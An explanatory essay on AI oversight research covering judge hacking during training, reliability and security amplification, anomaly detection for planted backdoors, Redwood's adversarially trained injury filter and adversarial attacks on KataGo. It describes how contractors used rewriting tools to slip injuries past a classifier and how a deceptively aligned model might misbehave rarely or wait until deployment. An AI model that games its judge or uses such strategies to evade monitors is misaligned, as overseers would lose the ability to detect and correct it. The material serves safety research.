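A detector's error rate on ordinary actions is weak evidence of its error rate on actions that training has selected for its approval. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies this point to most plans for aligning a powerful AI system, because they rely on helper systems to train or check it. If a helper supplies the reward, training reinforces actions that the helper wrongly scores highly just as it reinforces real successes. This can happen even if the main system doesn't understand the helper or want to deceive it.

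FAR.AI therefore gave its highest risk rating to methods that train on a learned reward or on an AI overseer's verdicts, including debate. It rated imitation learning lower because that method rewards the model for matching recorded examples. It also gave a fairly low rating to tools that only inspect a finished model. But a developer who adjusts and reinspects an expensive model each time it fails is searching for a version that passes. FAR.AI presented all these ratings as subjective. Its evidence included the finding that reward models for language models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers kept updating the reward models with fresh data.

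Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those judgments. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's verdicts did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

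The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct cannot exceed the model's error rate. Let a be the model's accuracy, m the share of correct answers the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, so the gap is (1 − a)f − am, which is at most 1 − a. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its reasoning, which left room for a gap of up to 80 percentage points. In a test where the model did reason and began with 84% accuracy, the gap was only about nine points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which for a capable model are the hardest ones.

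A better judge helps. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models against judges of different sizes and families. Each judge began with a threshold at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. These are some of the results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy at the start | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
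|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |

The largest Qwen judge, about 15 times the size of the model, held up best but still came to accept nearly half of the wrong answers. One wrong answer it accepted, from Wang's other model, was correct at every step except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The OLMo judge of similar size did much worse, so size alone does not make a judge robust. Across the 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less. With so few pairings, Wang could not separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of its lead over the model. These results support Christiano's preference for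 a strong overseer, but they do not show that training against an overseer is safe if its lead is large enough.

Judges can also become more reliable by solving the problem themselves first. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself. When Zhou used this judge to supply the reward, it accepted no wrong answers during training. But the method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly. Two good designs for a chemical plant, for example, may have little in common, so a judge cannot reject one just because it differs from its own.

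The same pressure appears outside maths. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that kept revising an agent to raise its score and found that the judge responded to particular keywords. Imitating the wording was easier than doing precise work. The paper argues that an optimizer moves towards cases where the judge is wrong, because points are easiest to gain there.

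Training a model against a judge does not expose all of the judge's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which mistakes the model will learn to exploit, based on how often it already produces a certain kind of answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In one control run, the model produced the relevant kind of answer only five times in 76,800 responses, and the exploit never became common. A more capable model might still find the undiscovered mistakes once the judge is in use.

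These experiments used small models and mostly easy tasks, so their percentages do not carry over to the strongest systems. Evidence from the board game Go suggests that greater ability may not be enough to make a system robust. FAR.AI compares amplification to a Go program searching through possible moves to improve on those its neural network first suggests. Its researchers trained an adversary to beat the superhuman program KataGo. The first version won 99% of games when KataGo did not search, but lost once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. A later version won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, although about 2,000 is enough for strongly superhuman play.

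### Voting among judges

An overseer made of many calls has many chances to go wrong. Suppose a verdict depends on ten decisions, each bad 1% of the time, and one bad decision spoils the result. The verdict is bad almost 10% of the time. If the next overseer combines ten such verdicts in the same way, it fails about 63% of the time. In 2016, Christiano therefore proposed reliability amplification, which aims to turn a system that usually works into one that works much more reliably.

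His method starts with three copies of the system. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system carries out the proposal with the most approval and breaks ties at random. In the simplest case the judges vote only yes or no, and the majority is wrong if at least two of them are wrong. If each is independently wrong with probability p, this happens with probability

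3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, the result is 0.0298%, or about three errors in ten thousand verdicts instead of a hundred. Christiano hoped that each round would remove more errors than amplification added, so that developers could alternate the two and end up with a more capable and more reliable system.

The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose half of each judge's errors come from a weakness they all share, so that all three are wrong together on 0.5% of inputs. The vote is then wrong at least 0.5% of the time, about 17 times as often as before. If they share all their errors, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, and three judges are no better than one. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes things worse on inputs where each copy is likely to fail. If each judge is wrong 90% of the time on some trick question, the majority is wrong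 97% of the time.

Zhou tested a panel of three judges, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, that accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after the model had trained against the Qwen judge alone. If the judges' errors were independent, their separate error rates would give 47%, so the failure came partly from coinciding errors and partly from how badly each judge did alone. Individually, they accepted between 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. Wrong answers that became more convincing to one judge also became more convincing to the others. Training against the whole panel did not fix this.

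Christiano listed further obstacles. Ordinary fault-tolerant computing relies on a single correct answer that every working copy will reach. An AI system may have 99 good options and one bad one, and if the good copies can't agree on which good option to take, a vote won't single out the bad one. In a long project, each copy may have its own plan, and choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy can finish. The copies also need roughly equal ability. If two are like ordinary people and the third is a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably win the argument.

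*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a newer method of combining several models that works even if an adversary controls some of them, as long as it controls fewer than half. The guarantees on safety, and on how often the system declines to answer, depend on how much the good models overlap in the outputs to which they assign high probability. The method does not include a way to obtain a majority of good models. If all the models learned the same weakness from similar training data, that majority may not exist on the inputs that matter.

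### Making bad inputs harder to find

Voting helps with random lapses but not with an input that defeats every copy. Christiano's companion idea, security amplification, aims to make such inputs harder to find. He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, and he wanted each round of amplification to multiply that difficulty. If an attacker needs an hour at first, 20 rounds that each double the time raise it to about a million hours, whereas 20 rounds that each add an hour raise it to only 21.

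He proposed to do this with meta-execution, in which no copy of the system reads the whole input. Suppose a system fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy learns only that the input is a sentence of several words. Separate copies each look at one word and answer questions about its meaning. The system can then work out that the sentence denies that someone is doing something, without any copy reading the phrase. The copies also partly randomize their wording, so an attacker can't easily make one copy say the phrase to another.

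An argument that is persuasive but wrong is harder to handle, because the system eventually has to judge whether the argument holds. Christiano suggested checking each inference separately and then asking whether the sequence of steps should have been convincing. He recognized that such an argument might pass these checks at every level, but he found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong one doing so. FAR.AI sees an advantage in amplification by imitation, since a copy has reason to avoid asking other copies questions that are likely to make them fail. But if one copy gives a bad answer, the error can spread to every conclusion that depends on it.

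Security amplification removes only the weaknesses a system inherits from the people it learned from, and training can add new ones. Security amplification also does not replace informed oversight, which the distillation step still needs. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. The idea has since largely dropped out of discussion. One reader who searched LessWrong for the two terms found a single passing reference in three years. Another reader doubted that a bureaucracy of many well-behaved agents would itself behave well.

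### Why an action looks benign

ARC hopes to repair its detector by looking at how the model arrived at an action. A proposal might look benign because it is benign, or because the model chose it to look that way. ARC thinks it should be possible to tell these two reasons apart inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do this by comparing the internal process behind a new output with the processes behind outputs that people trust, and flagging the output if they differ.

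ARC has a similar hope for an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The cameras show the diamond in its place, but an overseer who sees only the picture cannot tell whether the diamond is still there or a thief has taken it and tampered with the cameras. A detector that could track why the picture shows the diamond might notice that the reason had changed, even if it had never seen that kind of tampering.

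Researchers have tried simpler versions of this on language models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) uses models that have a normal and a "quirky" mode of behaviour. Many methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, rely on the trigger being a rare word or pattern. Anomaly detection does not, so in principle it could also find behaviour with a less obvious cause. Some of the paper's detectors use attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each part of a network affects its output.

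*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports stronger results on backdoors that researchers planted. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once a model had learned a simple backdoor well, the paper's new method and older methods that examine patterns of internal activity all scored above 0.94. Earlier work had shown that a model can learn to evade the older methods. The new method does not depend on those activity patterns, and it scored perfectly against a model trained to evade detection in this way.

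These scores are encouraging, but they are little evidence of how well a detector would handle one-in-a-billion events. A detector that caught every backdoor and wrongly flagged only one normal action in a thousand would have an AUROC of at least 0.999. Yet it would raise false alarms a thousand times as often as the detector in the earlier example, whose errors were already enough to hide a deceptive assistant. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves and knew which cases were anomalous. ARC needs a detector that works when the model has chosen how to look benign, possibly using the same planning abilities it uses for honest work.

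## Searching for failing inputs and training on them

A catastrophe detector can judge only the behaviour that someone shows it, so developers also need a way to find the situations in which a model would fail. In his 2016 model, Christiano began with an ideal case in which they can consult the detector as often as they like. They can then harden any learning algorithm by going through two steps before each real episode:

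1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the detector.
2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.

The real episode begins only once the search finds no failures. For a self-driving car, the search might try a street where a child runs out from behind a parked van while the low sun dazzles the camera. If the car hits the child, it trains on that transcript. The search then starts again, because the training may have made the car behave worse in other environments.

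Christiano noted that the process converges if the learner is competent. The number of catastrophes it finds is at most the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. A competent learner's total reward falls short of that policy's by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, for instance as c√n after n episodes, where c is a constant. Each catastrophe adds at least 1 to this shortfall, because the learner gets −1 where the safe policy would have got 0 or more. Leaving real episodes aside, m catastrophes therefore require m ≤ c√m, so m is at most c². If c is 100, the search can find at most 10,000 catastrophes. Real episodes raise the bound, because in each one the learner may earn up to 1 more than the safe policy and so offset one catastrophe.

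This argument holds only if a safe policy exists and the learner can find it. Christiano acknowledged that neural networks might learn too slowly or never converge, since their loss functions are not convex, but he thought this less likely to make the method fail than the search in step 1. That search is hard because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. If an environment sends the agent one of two signals at each step, an episode of 20 steps can unfold in about a million ways and an episode of 60 steps in about a billion billion. Real inputs vary much more. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10²³⁵ sequences of 50 words, and no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

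### A game against an adversary

Christiano's practical version replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment. The adversary and the agent take turns, and the adversary wins if the resulting transcript is catastrophic. Before each real episode, they play as follows:

1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Play one game and show the transcript to the detector.
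3. If the transcript is catastrophic, train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1, then go back to step 1.
4. If it is not, train the adversary on it with a reward of −1, add one to the counter and go back to step 2.

Once the adversary has lost N games in a row, the agent moves on to the real episode. Unlike random testing, the adversary learns from every game, so it can concentrate on situations where it is likely to win. If it won a game with the parked van, it will probably try hedges and bus shelters next.

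As with the random tests described earlier, N losses in a row by the adversary cannot rule out a rare failure. A larger N makes rare failures more likely to be found, but only if they are of a kind the adversary looks for. An adversary that tries only hidden pedestrians could lose a million games against a car that swerves into oncoming traffic whenever it sees a plastic bag.

Christiano called such adversaries red teams, a term for groups that attack their own side's defences to find weak points. He hoped an adversary could become so good at finding catastrophes that if it found none, the real environment would not produce any either. But he saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work on its own.

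### The min-max formula

Researchers who study image classifiers express adversarial training as a formula. Ordinary training, in the notation of *Training Robust Networks*, minimizes the expected loss E[L(f_θ(x), y)]. Adversarial training instead aims for

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. The pair is drawn from a distribution D, and E is the average over D. The network f has weights θ, and L is the penalty for its answer. The adversary adds a change δ to the photograph, chosen from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than 3%. It picks the δ that maximizes the penalty, and training adjusts θ to minimize the average of these worst penalties.

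The training program takes a small batch of photographs and searches for a harmful δ for each one. It then changes the weights to reduce the penalty on the altered photographs and repeats the process with another batch. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure by showing that the direction in which to move the weights is the same as if δ were fixed at its worst value. The theorem requires the true worst δ, which is usually impossible to find, so the quality of the training depends on the strength of the attack. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges δ in the direction that raises the penalty and pulls it back into Δ whenever it leaves.

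Suppose the penalty on a photograph is 0.1, and the worst permitted change would raise it to 5. An attack that only raises it to 0.3 gives training almost nothing to correct, and the developers may conclude that the network is robust. Several published defences failed in a related way. They made it harder for an attack to work out how to change the input to raise the penalty, but did not eliminate the harmful changes, which stronger attacks soon found.

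The formula is narrower than Christiano's model. It averages over the photographs in D and covers only failures close to each one, whereas his adversary can invent a whole situation. Ziegler and colleagues therefore follow Christiano in measuring ordinary performance and catastrophes separately, with functions r(x, y) and c(x, y) of an input x and an output y. Keeping the functions separate, rather than adding c to r as a huge penalty, lets developers optimize r with ordinary methods while the adversary concentrates on c, which is simpler.

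### Better than nature

Even an adversary that is free to try any input has to find failures before they occur in deployment. Christiano doubted in 2018 that any amount of testing could achieve this by itself. In his hypothetical example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so one computer would need a little over a year to find the 25th, and a thousand times as much searching would find only about ten more. Deployed systems will together encounter far more situations than any training procedure can create, so some failures will first appear in use.

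He responded by proposing ways to make the adversary's job easier. Researchers can look inside the model for the conditions under which it would fail and pass this information to the adversary. If they understand a possible failure, they can write training data for it instead of waiting for the adversary to find it. They can also allow a wider range of attacks, including ones that correspond to no real input. In 2021 he added that the adversary should be free to create implausible situations and to switch off the safeguards that would normally stop bad behaviour. His focus on malign failures also helps, because the adversary can ignore failures caused by confusion.

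A commenter on the 2018 proposals thought that an adversary with enough extra information might well find every important failure, but doubted whether anyone could know that it had. The adversary has to find every way a model can fail, because a single missed one is enough for the model to fail. A search that finds nothing looks the same whether or not any failures remain.

If developers can see only certain kinds of failure, repeated training on the failures they find will remove those kinds and may leave the rest. Christiano advised developers with any doubts about their methods to treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the whole project, rather than train the failure away and carry on. He also wanted them to check whether the red team would catch serious problems in artificial cases.

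### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research's injury filter was an early attempt at this kind of search on a language model without a formal definition of failure. Christiano hoped the project would aim for 10 to 30 nines of reliability. Ten nines means one failure in ten billion completions.

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, except that Redwood wanted a failure that people without special training could recognize and a task that a small model could learn fairly well. An injury counted if it was at least as serious as a bruise or a cut and the new sentence either introduced it or revealed it to be worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death also counted.

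A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which Redwood had fine-tuned on fan fiction, generated the sentences. A classifier with 304 million parameters then scored each sentence, with the score roughly estimating the probability that it contained an injury. The filter kept drawing sentences until one scored below a threshold, or stopped after 100 attempts. Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt and a completion, that paid workers had labelled. About 10% of the snippets contained an injury, because the researchers had selected for violent material.

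The researchers set the threshold as low as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. They chose thresholds of about 0.002, so the filter rejected any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. The filter rejected more than half of the sampled sentences, but raters still preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

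Such a strict filter reduced performance little, partly because a story can continue in many equally good ways. In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan pointed out to Ziegler, who led the project, that winning a game of Go requires much more precise steering. Ziegler agreed and expected that a filter this strict would reduce performance considerably on such tasks.

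### Three kinds of attack

The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and added the results to its training data:

- **Handwritten examples.** Contractors wrote prompts and completions on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it contained an injury. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- **Paraphrases.** GPT-3, a much larger language model from OpenAI, rewrote the handwritten examples with new names and details. The researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted and sent them to people for labelling.
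- **Tool-assisted rewrites.** Contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until the classifier accepted it. The page highlighted the words that most affected the score. A contractor who clicked on "sword" would see plausible replacements such as "katana" or "hammer", in order of how much each one lowered the score. This produced 4,904 examples.

Ziegler and colleagues let contractors write completions that the story model would almost never produce, partly because restricting the contractors would have slowed the work. The researchers also wanted to find every hole in the filter, including those that the present story model would never reach, because a future model might deliberately look for such holes.

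They compared four classifiers. The first was trained only on stories, and each later one added another kind of attack data. All four trained on the same number of labelled snippets, because each batch of attack data replaced an equal number of ordinary snippets. Attacks made up about 11% of the last classifier's data.

The human overseers disagreed about how to label only 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets, but about 10.2% of the adversarial ones. Skilled attackers had pushed the adversarial snippets towards the edge of the definition, where the overseers were least sure of their verdicts. Even 0.39% is about 130 times the failure rate Redwood was trying to measure, so a third person had to settle disagreements.

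### Failures in random samples

To measure ordinary failures, the researchers collected 100,033 fresh snippets without selecting for violence. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury, a rate of about 2.4%. The four classifiers performed as follows:

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Estimated failure rate of the filtered system (95% interval) | Raters' preference for filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
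| Stories only | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) | 49.4% |

The failure rate depends on how many sentences the filter draws for each prompt. The classifier may accept nearly every continuation of a quiet breakfast scene but only one in twenty in the middle of a sword fight. For the sword fight, the filter then draws about twenty sentences before it accepts one, and each of them could contain an injury that the classifier misses. The test set has only one sentence per prompt, so dividing the number of misses by the number of snippets gives too little weight to prompts like the sword fight.

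To correct for this, the researchers drew 100 further sentences for each prompt and recorded the share p(x) that the classifier accepted. They gave the prompt a weight w(x) = 1/p(x), which is 20 for the sword fight, and estimated the failure rate as

F = Σ w(x) c(x, y) / Σ w(x)

Both sums are over the snippets the classifier accepted, and c is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise. With so few misses, one miss can dominate the result. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their intervals were probably too narrow, because the sample could easily have contained none of the rare misses with large weights.

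Nearly all the improvement came before adversarial training began. The strict threshold and the first classifier cut the rate of injuries about 800-fold, from 2.4% to 0.003%. The later change from 0.003% to 0.002% is much too small to distinguish from chance. Together, the four classifiers missed only four distinct snippets, and the researchers considered just one clearly injurious. The final classifier caught that one and missed two doubtful cases, including a remark that someone "didn't look so good" last time.

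A commenter suggested that Redwood would have learned more from the project if false alarms had also mattered. Redwood could not have used such a strict threshold then, and errors would have been common enough to compare. Ziegler thought this might have been wise, although the four classifiers still differed little on ordinary stories at looser thresholds.

Ziegler told Filan that random failures and failures under attack loosely correspond to two strategies a deceptively aligned system could use. It could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably get through training without a failure but fail at some point in deployment. Or it could wait for clear evidence that it had been deployed before misbehaving. Filan suggested that it might also steer the world towards a situation unlike any in training and misbehave there. Ziegler replied that the steering itself would be unacceptable,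 and that the overseer should catch it then.

### Failures under attack

Adversarial training had a clearer effect on deliberate attacks. In the final version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues reported that contractors using the rewriting tools took an average of 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes (24 to 29) to fool the last. Without the tools, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, though the interval for the second figure was wide (31 to 67).

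An earlier, informal test with one contractor had suggested that the tools made attacks ten times as fast. In the larger experiment, they made attacks about one and a half times as fast against both classifiers. Redwood had also compared its tools with random sampling. To find one failure of the first classifier by random sampling, people would have to label about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tools could find one for about $8. A commenter objected that contractors without tools would also do far better than random sampling, and Ziegler agreed. At the same hourly cost, a contractor without tools could have found a failure for about $12.

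Later classifiers also resisted many of the attacks designed for earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on its predecessors, so most of its remaining weaknesses probably predated the new training. The successful attacks also became milder, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. In that sample, the worst example for the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died.

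One commenter asked whether the project had worked at all. Doubling the time attackers needed was some progress, but the commenter had hoped that an unassisted person would be unable to fool the classifier. If each round of work could double the time again, fifteen doublings would raise it from 13 minutes to nearly ten months of continuous effort. But the commenter guessed that the first doubling was by far the easiest, and Redwood had no evidence to the contrary.

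Ziegler admitted that he had also hoped for more. He thought the project had advanced attacks more than defences, and that the few thousand rewrites were not much training data for a model of this size. He still considered the classifier robust compared with most machine learning models, and guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure.

### Redwood's reassessment

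In September 2022 Redwood published a more critical account of the project. Redwood had originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The result fell well short, because failures still appeared in random samples and adversarial training had not measurably reduced them. Redwood regretted the positive tone of its first report and added a note to it. But it did not claim a clear negative result, since its training choices might explain the disappointing outcome.

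In further tests, a Redwood researcher spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools and produced a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough for the filter to accept it. So the milder failures that contractors had found were a poor guide to how bad the remaining ones could be.

A reader gave the same passage to GPT-3 and found that GPT-3 reliably recognized the injury if it went through the text step by step. Redwood answered that it expected this, because the researcher had built the passage to fool a different model. The relevant test would be to use the same tools against GPT-3 and see how long it took to find a failure.

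The classifier had also failed to learn the attacks it trained on. With the threshold loosened to 50%, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites that Redwood had held back for checking, although most rewrites of this kind contained injuries. Redwood thought its model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples. A larger model might do better, but Ziegler and colleagues expected that researchers would still face much the same problem, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

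Redwood also criticized how it had collected the attacks. It had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury vague. Training on vague examples, such as hints that someone had died the day before, did not teach the classifier to catch blatant ones, such as exploding eyes. Redwood thought it should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injuries they could get past the classifier.

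Redwood had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the tools, so they could repeat a trick that worked. It suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. If so, the increase from 13 minutes to 26 overstates the gain in robustness, because the contractors in the final test used much the same methods as those who supplied the training data. More frequent retraining would have made contractors look for new methods, and eventually for attacks with no recognizable style.

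The task was a poor model of the catastrophes Redwood feared because, as Christiano had admitted, the filter's failures are accidental. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes whether or not it was aligned. Redwood now preferred tasks in which failure requires skill, such as breaking into the data centre and sending its operators false reports. It expected a capable model with the right incentives to avoid such failures easily, because the model would only have to refrain from carrying out a complicated plan. A reader asked what the right incentives would be. That question is hard to answer for a deceptively aligned model, because training can reward restraint only in situations that someone has managed to create.

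Ziegler told Filan that he would also have used different definitions of injury for training and testing. Redwood had used one broad definition for both, so many of the recorded failures were arguable. Ziegler would have counted only obvious injuries as catastrophes in testing, and trained the system to avoid a wider range of cases. Borderline cases would then have counted as warnings.

Another reader asked why Redwood was not continuing the project if it knew what to change. Redwood replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that it could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check. It still thought adversarial training was one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes alignment. It took its results as evidence that a project that made many mistakes would not easily achieve robustness, but not that a better-run project on an easier task would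 fail.

### Whether a trained adversary could find more

Redwood relied mainly on human attackers, although Christiano's game calls for an adversary that learns. Redwood's first report argued that training such an adversary should not work. If the classifier and the adversary start from the same pre-trained model, they know roughly the same things. So if the adversary can learn to produce a certain kind of injury reliably, the classifier should be able to learn to recognize it from equivalent data, and such injuries would no longer fool the classifier.

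Ziegler and colleagues tried something similar once. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing snippets on which the two disagreed strongly, since at least one had to be wrong. Often the mistake was a false alarm by one classifier rather than an injury the other had missed. The language model also kept producing similar snippets. The researchers did not pursue the method or collect careful data on it, so its failure is weak evidence for the general argument.

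Filan objected that a trained adversary does give the classifier new information, because people label the snippets it produces. Ziegler conceded that the argument had been "a little bit overstated" and that an adversary could help with exploration by proposing snippets about which the classifier is uncertain or probably wrong. He still held that, without much additional data, an adversary that starts with the same knowledge as the classifier should not be able to produce failures reliably. Redwood later added a note to its first report that it no longer fully stood by its answers to this and related questions.

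The remaining argument rules out only a reliable adversary, and an unreliable one could still be useful. If an adversary succeeded once in a hundred attempts, people checking its output would find failures about 300 times as fast as with random samples. The paraphrases did much better than that. GPT-3 could not tell which of its rewrites contained an injury that the classifier had missed, but labellers found one in 21% of those the classifier accepted. This was not a fair test of Redwood's claim, because GPT-3 was a bigger model and began with examples that people had written. But Ziegler and colleagues thought the paraphrases helped mainly because people can recognize an injury faster than they can invent one, and that would also be true of paraphrases from a smaller model.

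Automatic attacks from the research literature also needed human judgment. A program can replace words until the classifier's score falls, but someone has to check that the new version still describes an injury. Ziegler observed that if another model could make that check reliably, Redwood should have used that model as its classifier.

Filan also wondered whether an adversary might exploit information that the classifier contains but does not use, for example by noticing a dangerous pattern in one of its layers. Ziegler doubted this would often work, because ordinary training could usually adjust the weights to use the same information. He allowed for exceptions where no series of small adjustments would lead the classifier to use it.

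Redwood's argument applies to models that fail through ignorance. But a deceptively aligned model may know that an action is catastrophic and take it anyway, so an adversary can provoke the failure without knowing more than the model. The adversary has to create a situation in which the model concludes that it is time to act, but the model may be able to tell that the situation is a test.

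## Later tests of adversarial training in Go programs and language models

Redwood suspected that its injury filter fell short partly because the model was small and had trained on few attacks. If so, a more capable system or more adversarial training might close the gap between average and worst-case performance. The board game Go is a favourable test because the best programs already play far better than people, and the rules determine who has won, which gives researchers perfect oversight automatically.

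### Superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Training against an opponent that was always trying to win gave it strong average play but not strong worst-case play. FAR.AI's adversary beat KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), training that adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

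Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo by steering the game into positions with a ring of connected stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer had not designed it to resist such attacks, so it seemed possible to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For each defence, they froze the defended program and trained new adversaries against it. The adversaries could see what the program's network would suggest in any position, but not its weights.

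The developer had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games began from handmade positions containing such rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary never beat the retrained program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computation as the defence, it won 92% of its games. Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but a further adversary beat the version from May 2024.

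Tseng and colleagues next ran an arms race much like the game Christiano had proposed. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained on games against both itself and the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. KataGo learned to beat nearly every adversary it had met, as long as it examined at least 16 positions per move. It still lost a few games to these adversaries, even though they played badly by ordinary standards.

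The remaining defence used a different kind of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network evaluates groups of stones locally and so makes mistakes on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design without that built-in preference for local patterns. It won two of three games against professionals but also evaluated the rings incorrectly.

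New adversaries beat all three kinds of defended program:

| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Handmade positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Handmade positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Handmade positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, against its final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, against an outside adversary | 512 | 81% |
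| Arms race, against the same outside adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary from outside the arms race almost stopped winning once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, and 512 positions per move is already enough for superhuman play.

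Most of the reliable attacks still used a ring. The new rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but a person would defend against them in much the same way. KataGo could learn to handle any fixed version with little computing power, but it did not learn what the versions had in common. Christiano's argument that the search for failures must end assumes that the learner generalizes well from the failures it has seen. If it learns each variation separately, the search can go on for a very long time. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

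These results are strong evidence that high average ability does not ensure worst-case robustness, even with perfect verdicts. They are less relevant to Christiano's narrower hope of excluding malign failures, because KataGo's misjudgments are benign.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied whether larger language models are harder to attack. The 2025 version covers two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with sizes from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. The attacks were programs that add a short string to a text and keep changing the string until the model gives the wrong answer. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before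 the attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task of choosing the longer of two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen models refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, but Howe and colleagues thought this was probably because these models had received safety training.

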